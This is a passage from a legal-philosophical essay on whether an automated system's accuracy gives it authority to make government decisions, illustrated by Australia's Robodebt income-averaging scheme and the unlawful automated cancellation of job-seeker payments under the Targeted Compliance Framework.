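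Estlund's argument has another problem when the decision is about a benefit payment. It works best for moral and religious questions, on which people disagree about who the experts are. Whether a claimant paid $310 a week in rent is not that kind of question. Viehoff observes that two people with different ideas about medicine can still agree that a doctor is good, because both can see her success rate. Similarly, all reasonable people might come to accept that a program calculates benefits better than the staff do. Disagreement about expertise would then no longer support the second premise.

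Viehoff distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill the offices that people already have reason to obey. Suppose the rules say that an office should go to the wisest candidate, and the selectors give it to somebody else by mistake. The wisest candidate has a legitimate complaint, but the person selected has the power. Likewise, a program with an excellent record may have a strong claim to be chosen, but the officials keep the job until somebody with the power to choose the program does so, even if everyone agrees that the program is better at it.

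### Raz and the official bound by a statute

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the strongest account in which accuracy does seem to create authority. Its central claim, which he called the normal justification thesis, is that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons she already has by treating the first person's directives as binding than by deciding for herself (*Authority*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). For example, people already have reason to pay a fair share towards public services, and a tax authority can work out the amounts better than they can. Its directive replaces their own calculations rather than adding one more consideration to weigh.

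*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) explains conditions that Raz added. Getting a decision right must matter more than making it oneself, so even a perfect matchmaker would have no authority over whom anyone marries. People must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the supposed authority is legitimate.

Viehoff gives an example in which expertise creates a duty to obey. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board who cannot treat him herself tells another passenger what to do. That passenger ought to follow her instructions because she gave them, although nobody appointed her. The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that expertise can never make anyone's instructions binding. But the doctor's power covers only how to save this patient, and it ends when the emergency ends.

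The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected to Raz with the case of a financial adviser. A client might do much better by following the adviser's instructions exactly, but she doesn't have to answer to him if she ignores them. Raz replied that a duty to follow directives need not come with a right to demand obedience. This reply saves his thesis by weakening it, but a department that cancels a pension does claim to be entitled to enforce its decision.

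Most of these examples involve a private person deciding whom to obey. Waldron (2003), in *Authority for Officials*, points out that questions of authority also arise between officials and institutions. For example, an Act may allow a benefits officer to cancel a payment if she is satisfied that the recipient has moved abroad. If a program is better than she is at identifying who has moved, does the normal justification thesis give it authority over her?

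If the officer treated the program's results as binding, she would do better at cancelling only the payments of people who had left. But she also has a duty to satisfy herself that each person has left, and she would fail in that duty every time, even when the program was right. So the program's accuracy alone does not show that she would do better overall by obeying it. Its results are still evidence, as they were for the permits manager. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. The program can have a good deal of theoretical authority over the officer without having any power to make her decision.

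A defender of Raz could object that this assumes the Act has authority, when the Act should have to pass the same test. Perhaps the officer would do more good by ignoring it. Raz did think that states claim more authority than they have, but he also thought that a major source of their authority, perhaps the main one, was their ability to coordinate people. A department would coordinate very little if each officer obeyed whichever program she thought best. The objection also concerns only what the officer morally ought to do. Even if she had a moral duty to obey the program, the Act's legal condition would stay the same.

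### What insisting on authority costs

The colleague with the error rates wants to know why people should suffer mistakes that a machine would not have made, and she may not care much about either theory.

Her case has scholarly support. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that government already runs on algorithms, in officials' heads and in their procedures, and that these suffer from poor memory, fatigue and bias. They ask whether digital algorithms will work better than human ones, not whether the digital ones are perfect. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, they add that the limits of human judgement have at times led to major tragedies. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and notes that an algorithm's faults are often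 easier to correct than a person's.

Coglianese and Lai advise public officials to decide case by case whether to adopt a system. They do not argue that a system can do without a legal basis, but a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can take the comparison further. Suppose a department decides 100,000 claims a year. Its officers get 8 per cent of them wrong, and a system with no authority would get 1 per cent wrong. Insisting on authority then means 7,000 more wrong decisions a year. Some of these will leave people unable to pay their rent, and the officers' authority does little to reduce that harm.

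One reply is that an error rate leaves out most of what is at stake. Wrongly stopping a disabled man's payment is worse than overpaying someone by $10, and people disagree about how many overpayments are worth accepting to prevent one such case. They also disagree about how much accuracy to give up for privacy, or for a chance to explain oneself to a person. The abstract of *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, which is optimistic about automation, warns that a smarter and more accountable state might still be less empathic. Anyone who switches on an unauthorised system makes these trade-offs for everyone else, in place of legislators, who can answer for them at an election.

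Predictability matters too, for much the same reason that courts let ordinary mistakes stand. If being right gave someone power, a cancellation letter would have no settled force while anyone disputed it, and officials in two offices, each sure they were right, might send a woman opposite letters. Viehoff similarly argues that obeying an expert helps only if people can identify the expert more reliably than they can answer the original question. People can usually find out who holds an office more easily than they can find out who is right.

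People must also be able to change the rule by voting. If a system's power came from its accuracy, the system would keep that power until something more accurate came along, whatever the voters wanted. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that agencies often know more about their subject than the legislatures that create them, yet hold only limited, delegated power. A legislature can narrow that power or take it back. Even so, experts are already hard to control, a problem the paper traces in the United States to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission for the railways. Governments need such expertise to deal with new technology, but it makes their work harder for courts, legislators and the public to follow.

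Consequentialists have a good answer to the point about voting: if officials exist to carry out what the legislature decided, a system that applies the Act correctly more often does that job better. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* raises this possibility. But the legislature also decided who should apply the Act, and a system that ignores that part of the statute is not carrying out what the legislature decided.

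The 7,000 people still matter. They are a strong reason for the department to ask for authority quickly and, if the Act allows it, to have its officers use the system's results as advice in the meantime. Even so, the delay will harm some people.

### The perfect assessor

A hypothetical case without any error helps to test both sides. A retired actuary named Ruth builds a program at home that always works out correctly what the social security Act entitles each person to. Nobody has appointed Ruth or her program, but the program uses a login that the department forgot to cancel and starts correcting payments. A man whom the department has underpaid for years begins to receive an extra $90 a fortnight. A woman whom it has overpaid loses $60 a fortnight and gets a letter demanding $2,000.

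The assessor can be perfect only where the Act gives a single right answer, such as a rate fixed by age and income. Where an officer has discretion, such as whether to waive a debt, there is no decision for the assessor to match until she makes one. The assessor could predict her choice, but predicting a choice is different from making it. It could instead pick the outcome it rated best, but reasonable people would disagree about whether that outcome was best, and Estlund's objection would then apply in full.

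The consequentialist's case is strong where there is a single right answer, because everyone ends up with exactly what Parliament promised. Raz's thesis adds support only if the woman knows that the assessor's arithmetic is perfect. She would be foolish to trust her own arithmetic over the assessor's, but she doesn't know this, because Ruth's letter looks like a scam to her.

Suppose everyone does know. Viehoff distinguishes obeying a directive from doing what one had to do anyway. If the Act itself makes the woman liable for any overpayment, she owed the $2,000 before the letter arrived and only learned the amount from it. If the Act creates a debt only when an officer makes a determination, she doesn't owe anything yet. Either way, the assessor's accuracy has not put her under a new obligation. Nor does it entitle Ruth to take the $60, just as a neighbour who correctly works out what you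 owe him isn't entitled to take the money from your wallet.

The underpaid man is a harder case for anyone defending authority. The assessor has not coerced him, and he needed the money. An official who insisted on taking back the $90 so that the department could pay it properly later would be cruel and rather foolish. But an officer who learns of the mistake can authorise the right payment the same day.

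Parliament could also appoint the assessor by passing a law that gives its results legal effect. This would keep all the accuracy and require only some drafting. The two sides would then disagree only if legislators looked at the error figures and voted no. In that case, to keep the assessor running, the consequentialist has to say that its accuracy entitles Ruth to overrule the legislators. Some people might accept that in a famine, much as they accept the doctor's orders on the plane. But for ordinary benefits, it would mean that anyone with a good enough program could take over a public function against the legislature's wishes, which seems worse than the errors. This is the case for treating authority as a non-compensatory condition, meaning that an action without it is blocked however well it scores on everything else. Designers can write the condition into a system in that form.

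### Power that people cannot follow

The assessor would have legal authority if Parliament appointed it, but some philosophers would still doubt its legitimacy.

One of them is Seth Lazar, whose work Abiri (2026) summarises in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. Lazar calls systems like this "automatic authorities" because they largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. He argues that whoever designs and deploys them owes the public an explanation that lets a reasonable person determine whether she is being governed legitimately. If nobody could explain how the assessor reached its results, claimants could not check that it had followed the Act, even though it always had.

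The philosopher John Danaher is more pessimistic. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he modelled his argument on Estlund's case against rule by experts, with algorithms in the experts' place. He worried that public decisions would come to depend on systems that leave people little room to take part. He doubted that either resisting such systems or finding ways to live with them would work without giving up other things people value. A vote in Parliament partly answers this worry, since people took part in the decision to appoint the assessor, but it does not help a claimant who wants to dispute a result she cannot understand.

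Abiri thinks that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, and compares it to social media companies, which gave people far more ways to speak and still lost their trust. But Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that power is rightful. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) object when writers on automated systems confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, because for them the question is why those in control are entitled to make the decisions at all. Neither public approval nor accuracy gives a decision-maker legal power. If a council surveyed its residents and nine in ten were happy for the mail room clerk to cancel parking permits, the clerk would still have no power to do so.

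## Robodebt: a debt scheme without a legal basis

Unlike the mail room clerk, who had no power to cancel a parking permit, the officials who ran Robodebt had a power to recover overpaid benefits. But they often lacked evidence that a particular person had been overpaid. This was a problem of accuracy, and it also meant that they had not met a condition for using the power.

The Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits through its Centrelink service, ran Robodebt in several versions from July 2015 to November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) wrote that the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in 2023 that the scheme's method did not produce accurate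 results or comply with the Social Security Act.

### From a year's pay to a debt

Benefits for people who are studying or out of work depend on what they earn each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker over a tax year. For years before Robodebt, the department compared the two sets of figures and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff picked about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

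Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt without any of this work. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the process ran roughly as follows.

1. A program compared a person's earnings in the tax office's records with what she had reported to Centrelink.
2. If the figures differed, the department wrote to her and told her to confirm or correct the tax figures, usually online.
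3. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the tax figures, the program spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had given. This was often the whole year, or 26 fortnights. The method is called income averaging.
4. The program recalculated her benefit as if she had earned the average amount in every fortnight.
5. If she had received more than the recalculated benefit, the department claimed the difference as a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

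Some people set off the averaging in step 3 by logging on and confirming a correct total for the year, without being warned that the department would then average it. Many others never saw the letter, because the debts went back years and the department wrote to old addresses. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017, the online version had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had processed.

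### An illustrative example

The figures here are invented and the benefit rule is simplified. Nadia earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings, which she reports correctly. A recipient can earn $150 a fortnight before her benefit falls (the free area), and then loses 60 cents of benefit for each further dollar (the taper). Averaging gives:

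- Earnings for the year: $1,000 × 13 = $13,000
- Average per fortnight: $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500
- Benefit reduction per fortnight: ($500 − $150) × 0.60 = $210
- Claimed debt: $210 × 13 = $2,730

Nadia owes nothing, but a penalty would raise the claim against her to $3,003. The arithmetic is all correct, so the program would pass a test of whether it applied its formula properly.

Colin also earns $13,000 in the year, but at a steady $500 a fortnight. He too spends 13 fortnights on benefit, and he tells Centrelink that he is earning nothing. Bev earns $1,000 a fortnight during her 13 fortnights on benefit, hides it from Centrelink, and does not work for the rest of the year.

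| | Real earnings in each benefit fortnight | Real overpayment | Debt claimed by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | $0 | $0 | $2,730 |
| Colin | $500 | $2,730 | $2,730 |
| Bev | $1,000 | $6,630 | $2,730 |

Bev's figure assumes her full benefit was at least $510 a fortnight. The three have the same annual total, so averaging produces the same debt for each of them. Nadia actually owed nothing, Colin owed exactly that amount, and Bev owed more than twice as much.

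### Why the Act did not allow it

Parliament set these benefits by the fortnight so that people would get help in the weeks when they had little or no income. Under the Act, an overpayment was a debt "if, and only if" a provision expressly made it one. The main provision covered people who had received a payment they were not entitled to. For Austudy, a benefit for students aged 25 or older, income affected entitlement in the fortnight when the student first earned or received it. To recover money from Nadia, an official therefore had to know what she earned in the fortnights when she was on benefit, which cannot be worked out from her annual total.

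Brumby-Rendell (2019), a lawyer at Victoria Legal Aid, added several arguments in *Written Submissions of the Applicant* on behalf of Deanna Amato, a former student challenging her debt. The Act let officials spread income over longer periods in some listed situations, so Parliament knew how to permit averaging and had not permitted it here. The Act also let the department demand records from employers and banks, so it had no good reason to guess. Finally, averaging made recipients prove that they had been entitled to their benefits, although the Act required the department to establish that they had not.

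Those were one side's arguments, and no judge ruled on them. But the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, had similarly concluded in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish that a debt existed, or how large it was, without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared.

Like averaging, the requests for information and the penalty lacked a clear legal basis. The department's letters told people "You need to tell us", but it did not issue them under any of the provisions that let it demand information. The Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had considered what entitled the department to an answer, and no evidence that officials had thought about the grounds for the penalty. The Act allowed a penalty only if the recipient had failed to give information that the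 law required, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information, and even a correctly calculated debt would not have shown either.

### Deanna Amato's $1.48

Amato worked at a café and began full-time study in February 2012. She received Austudy from April to June and reported what she earned each fortnight. Her employer told the tax office that it had paid her $24,811 over the tax year, which comes to about $949 a fortnight if spread evenly.

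*Statement of Agreed Facts*, recorded by the government's lawyer (Schwarz, 2019), sets out what both sides agreed happened next. In 2017 the department sent letters to an address that Amato had left three years earlier, and one came back. In February 2018 an officer phoned her on two consecutive days and left messages. Fifty-three minutes after the second call, an officer applied the averaged figures to her record.

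By then the scheme required staff to take part in each case but gave them little discretion. Under their instructions, they could use averaged tax data as "suitable information" about a person's income, but not the fortnightly amounts the person had reported at the time, unless somebody had verified them. Amato's file held evidence of income for the relevant fortnights, but the officer had to use a figure averaged from the whole year instead.

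The department demanded $3,215.38 from Amato, including a penalty, and in September 2018 it took $1,709.87 from her tax refund. She found out in January 2019. After she complained, the department noticed that it had charged her for a fortnight in which it had paid her nothing, and cut the claim to $2,754.82. It asked her employer and bank for records only after she went to court. The records showed that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight but underpaid her by $485.16 overall.

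The department then dropped the debt and returned the refund, which might have ended the case. But Amato also wanted interest, and Brumby-Rendell argued that the court could not rule on that without first deciding whether the department had acted lawfully.

The government conceded in the week before the hearing. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared that the decision-maker had no material that could prove the debt and "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in the amount claimed, as The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reported. The government also gave up the penalty and the seizure of the refund.

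Both parties had agreed to these orders, as Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) acknowledges, so the judge did not hear the two sides argue the point or give a contested judgment on it. Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt* slightly overstates the outcome when it describes averaging as "ruled unlawful". Still, the government had a great deal of money at stake and strong reason to fight the case if it thought it could win.

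### When averaging gets the right answer

Colin's case separates legality from accuracy because he really was overpaid by $2,730, whereas Amato's debt was both unlawful and inaccurate. His case raises the question of whether the department's decision was lawful if it had only his annual total when it demanded the money.

The closest thing to an official answer is a declaration that Murphy made in 2021, when he approved the settlement of a class action over the scheme. It says that a decision based solely on averaged tax data "was not validly made" if the government had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly income, and no other evidence to support its assumption. Validity therefore depends on the evidence the government had when it made the decision. The declaration makes no exception for people who turn out to owe exactly the amount claimed.

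So the decision about Colin was invalid for the same reason as the decision about Nadia. The official had no more evidence than the permits manager had with her photograph of an empty parking space.

A government lawyer could reply that Colin's debt existed anyway. The Act provides that the overpayment "is a debt" without mentioning any official's decision, so perhaps a demand is lawful whenever the person really owes the money. Colin would lose on this reading. Brumby-Rendell argued, as a fallback, that Amato would win even if this reading was right.

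Amato's main argument relied on *Director-General of Social Services v Hangan*, a 1982 case about an earlier version of the same provision. Justice Fitzgerald accepted that the department's power to recover an overpayment depended on the facts, but he held that an official first had to determine that those facts existed. If that is right, Colin is liable under the Act, but the department may not collect until somebody has lawfully decided that he owes the money.

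The department might also argue that the error was not material, because Colin's payslips would have led to the same debt. But the file held an annual total and Colin's own reports of no income, and an official who applied the Act properly to that evidence would probably have found no debt proved. The error therefore probably changed the outcome, even if a better file would later have supported the claim. The declaration does not settle this point, and it would be a weak precedent because the parties had agreed to its wording.

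The department could have fixed Colin's case fairly easily by asking his employer how much he earned each fortnight and then deciding again. The calculation and the amount would have been the same, but evidence would have supported them. Suppose instead that Nadia's employer had mistakenly written that she earned a steady $500 all year. An official who reasonably relied on that letter would have reached the wrong answer, but the decision would probably have stood until Nadia challenged it, like the permits manager's ordinary mistake over a photograph.

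About 202,000 people in the class action had debts that were not based on averaging. The department had assessed most of these debts from payslips, bank statements and other information that people provided, sometimes after receiving a Robodebt letter. Murphy thought these people's claims were weak, even though they had been through the same scheme.

A lack of evidence therefore makes wrong answers more likely, and it leaves a legal condition for using the power unmet even when the answer is right.

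Authority still depends partly on accuracy, because a method has to be reasonably reliable before its output counts as evidence about anyone. If the department had known that people in Colin's job nearly always earn the same amount each fortnight, his annual total might have been some evidence of what he earned while on benefit. The declaration does not settle how strong such evidence would have to be. But the official needs it when she makes the decision, even if she later turns out to be right.

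### How averaging dropped out of the Cabinet paper

Government lawyers saw the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, the Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for benefits policy, asked its own lawyers about the idea, and they were concerned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. At about the same time, a policy adviser wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and that a debt calculated this way might be wrong.

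The Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed the legal advice to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. But Social Services officials told Human Services in early 2015 that the law would need to change. Nobody asked the Solicitor-General before the scheme started, as one of the inquiry's barristers pointed out in a hearing that Government News covered.

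In February 2015 Human Services officials sent ministers a written proposal, advising that the plan needed new legislation. The officials also recognised that averaged data could not be relied on for accurate results, according to *Justice for Robodebt*, a set of slides about the inquiry. On 20 February the Social Services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

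By 3 March officials had drafted a version for Cabinet that did not mention averaging or legal risk. The draft stated that the plan needed no legislation and, falsely, that it would not change how the department assessed income. It still projected 866,857 reviews and savings of $1.1 billion, close to the earlier estimate of $1.2 billion. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped from the plan within eleven days.

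To act lawfully, the government would have had to ask Parliament for the power, which would have meant retrospectively changing the basis on which people had received benefits years before. The commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and from the public. A government might not want to ask for that reason, but the opportunity for such opposition is a large part of why the power belongs to Parliament.

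### Repairs to accuracy

In September 2016 the department expanded the scheme from a trial of about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 notices a week. By December newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about them from debt collectors. One report concerned a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts and that the department was adding penalties without confirming that it had reached the person.

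Most of these warnings were about accuracy and fairness, and the department responded to some of them. It paused the online system in January 2017. In the version that followed in February, it sent the first letter by registered post and staff attempted two phone calls. The department also hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme's clumsier parts. These changes probably spared some people a false debt by giving more of them a chance to send in payslips. But if someone did not respond, the department still averaged their income, even though their silence was not evidence that they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

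Social Services responded to the legal objection by obtaining a new opinion in early 2017 from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient had not supplied information. The lawyer cited no statute or case for this. Mark Gladman, a lawyer at Human Services, later told the inquiry that he had also raised concerns in 2017. Holmes described departmental advice on averaging as "about as lame as you can get", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

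### An ombudsman's report on the wrong question

The Commonwealth Ombudsman had begun an investigation in January 2017 that included the scheme's legality. Social Services gave him the new advice but not the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials provided it and said that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. This was untrue because the plan had always included that step, and such a change would not have resolved the legal problem.

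The Ombudsman was not persuaded enough to state explicitly that averaging was lawful, but he decided not to question its legal authority in his report. In April 2017 he wrote that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information" and that its rules accurately captured the requirements of law and policy. But averaging will always look accurate in this sense when the only information available is an annual total, as it would have in Nadia's case. Ministers and officials then cited the report to journalists, opposition politicians and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was legal.

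He raised the legal question again in 2018. Officials told him that averaging used the best available evidence and applied only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide better evidence, and they dissuaded him from mentioning legality in his 2019 report.

### Fixing the case and keeping the method

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in about 29 decisions up to the end of May 2017. In one of them, on 8 March 2017, it explicitly found the method unlawful. Such a decision settles one person's case and does not bind the department in others, but the department's only respectable choices were to appeal or to stop averaging.

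Human Services neither applied the tribunal's decisions to other cases nor appealed them. It obtained other evidence for the individual case, as the tribunal directed, and went on averaging everyone else's income. It treated a finding about its legal power as an error in one person's file. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish first-level social security decisions, so few outsiders could see the pattern. Murphy observed that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding these decisions or by appealing so that a court could settle the question.

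In 2018 another tribunal decision finally led Social Services to consult a law firm, Clayton Utz. In August the firm sent draft advice that the department could not determine someone's entitlement by averaging annual tax data. The department did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

Madeleine Masterton, another former recipient, sued in early 2019. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish her debt, because her income had not been consistent, and that no statute let Human Services treat averaging as if it could. The department could defend averaging and get a ruling, or recalculate her debt from other evidence, arrive at zero and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate, but the lawyers persuaded it to ask for the Solicitor-General's opinion. That opinion led to the settlement with Amato and, on 19 November 2019, to an announcement that the department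 would stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data.

### Who knew

When Murphy approved the class action settlement, he thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and added that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission had much more evidence, including more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses. It found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In a sealed chapter, since released, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates federal public officials. The anti-corruption commission declined to act in 2024. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a retired High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reopened the matter.

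The National Anti-Corruption Commission published the results in March 2026 in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). A deputy commissioner found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015, while the two departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The deputy commissioner found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had also engaged in serious corrupt conduct, by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The deputy commissioner found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. The commission referred nobody to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

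These findings are about honesty and don't affect the scheme's illegality. Even if all six had acted in good faith, the department would have had no power to raise Nadia's debt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, some of them about automated systems in general. Others would make it harder to overlook a legal warning. The Commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law "in order to be lawfully implemented", and that officials attach any legal advice on the point. It also recommended that departments record why they leave any legal advice in draft, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-level social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law.

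The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had made the changes to the budget process. It thought that these changes and the rules on dealing with the Ombudsman should be enough to prevent the same misconduct. They will help most when a proposal describes the scheme truthfully. The Cabinet version of Robodebt left out averaging, and a lawyer who had read only that version might reasonably have agreed that the scheme needed no new legislation.

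## Cancelled job-seeker payments and aged care funding: two opposite failures

The system that cancelled unemployment payments under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework had a legal basis when it started in July 2018, unlike Robodebt's averaging, which never had one. The system lost that basis in April 2022, when Parliament changed one word of the relevant Act and nobody updated the software to match. The Integrated Assessment Tool, which has set funding for older people's care at home since November 2025, has the opposite problem. Its legal basis looks sound, but the trained assessors who use it have no power to correct a result they think is wrong.

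### From "must" to "may"

People on unemployment payments in Australia have to complete tasks such as searching for jobs and attending appointments. Contractors called employment services providers set most of these tasks. Someone who misses one without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, checks whether she can meet her requirements. If she can, she enters the Penalty Zone. Her first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment, and her second costs two weeks'. After the third, she loses the payment altogether and has to wait four weeks and apply again.

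The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out the law behind these penalties, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act. If a person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and could not satisfy the decision-maker that they had a reasonable excuse, the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel their payment. In practice, an official considered the excuse at the third failure. If the official rejected it, they recorded the failure on the computer system, which immediately cancelled the payment. The software applied the Act faithfully, because the official had nothing left to decide after rejecting the excuse.

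On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may". The two conditions stayed the same, but an official who rejected an excuse now also had to consider whether cancelling was the right response. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

Suppose two people, Dean and Joy, each commit a third failure in the Penalty Zone without a reasonable excuse. Dean has ignored his provider for months. Joy overslept, missed her morning appointment and came in that afternoon.

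| | Law before April 2022 | Law from April 2022 | The system, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dean** | The official must cancel | The official chooses, and probably cancels | Cancels |
| **Joy** | The official must cancel | The official chooses, and probably does not cancel | Cancels |

After the amendment both cancellations lack authority, but only Joy's is probably also the wrong answer.

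The Ombudsman concluded that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. The Secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, paused cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Ombudsman's conclusion is an opinion and not a court ruling, but the department accepted all of the recommendations.

The Act already had a deeming provision covering computer programs, so the law allowed a machine to make decisions. The problem was that nobody had considered whether to cancel the payments. An official took part in every case, but this did not help, because the official assessed only the job seeker's excuse and the agencies had not changed their procedures to make officials consider cancellation next.

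A further 45 people wrongly lost their payments through automated cancellations after the Secretary had decided to pause cancellations. These cancellations were made under section 42AM, which covers people who do not make contact again within four weeks of a notice telling them to. The Secretary paused cancellations under that section on 24 September 2024.

### How two agencies missed the change

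DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to "better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it had planned no changes to either. This is hard to reconcile with the new wording, since the existing practice was to cancel every time. The department's policy team knew the system cancelled payments automatically and assumed the lawyers knew too. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording would do, and later explained that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

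On 23 April 2021, about a month before the government introduced the bill, Services Australia wrote to DEWR asking for more detail on the removal of "must". It described a meeting about this and its other questions as "critically important". The two agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that, as it understood the discussion, Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had considered the removal, and no sign that it raised the issue again.

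To guard against problems with automation, the same amending Act required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules for employment services on matters such as fair hearings, human rights, bias and privacy. DEWR drafted one and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. After the Royal Commission into the unlawful Robodebt scheme reported, the Secretary delayed the framework so that it would be consistent with the government-wide rules on automated decisions that the Commission had recommended. In August 2025, more than three years after Parliament required the framework, the Secretary still had not made it. The Ombudsman pointed out that the Secretary could have made the framework and revised it later.

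### The errors that testing found

From 2020 to 2024, DEWR staff found five programming errors in the same system. The first two kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long and affected 1,165 job seekers. The fix for those two caused a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. The fourth put 88 people into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished checking whether they could meet their requirements. The fifth cancelled some payments two days early. Staff identified the first error in April 2020, but it lasted until 2023.

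Outside lawyers, rather than the department, noticed the unlawful cancellations in September 2023 while advising on something else.

The difference probably lies in what the department was testing. Its technical tests compared the software with "business rules", the written instructions that programmers work from. A programming error makes the software depart from those rules, so a good tester can find it. But the cancellation step followed its business rule exactly, and the rule no longer matched the Act. Most of DEWR's other checks dealt with the content of individual decisions. Services Australia had a process for spotting decisions that legislation did not support, but the Ombudsman thought it unlikely to have caught these cancellations because the agency already assumed that the automated step was lawful.

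The system had problems of correctness as well as authority. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the software and reported in June 2025 that it had become increasingly unstable, and that its logic did not match the policy or what Parliament intended. Deloitte could give no assurance about the software's decisions. But fixing every programming error would still have left the cancellations unlawful.

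After the lawyers' warning, DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and kept cancelling payments until July. The Ombudsman accepted that in September 2023 it was unclear when to stop, but thought the department knew enough by March to act. By continuing, the department left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

### The people who lost their payments

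The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) put the number of unlawful decisions at 985, affecting the same 964 people. Nobody can say how many of those decisions were also wrong, because that depends on what an official would have decided after considering each person's circumstances, and no official had considered them.

If officials had used their discretion to consider people's circumstances, they would probably have decided some of these cases differently. Among those affected, 24 per cent had a recorded difficulty such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy, which an official might well have weighed. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of the group but only about 16 per cent of people using the main employment service in roughly the same period. These figures don't prove that any particular cancellation was wrong.

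By 1 December 2025, DEWR had reviewed all the cancellations and recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases. With help from Services Australia, it had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80. This was about $1,445 each, or close to four weeks of the lowest unemployment payment at 2025 rates. The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable, because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses that the government had caused.

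The second investigation also covered the steps before cancellation. Providers often gave Services Australia too little information to judge whether a person could meet their requirements or had an excuse for missing them, and reviewers overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions. So even the finding that someone had no reasonable excuse, which the law had always left to an official, may often have been based on too little information. The department accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

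The 964 may be a small part of the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted concerns about other cancellations under section 42AM, citing a *Guardian* analysis that put the number of people with illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000.

### An algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

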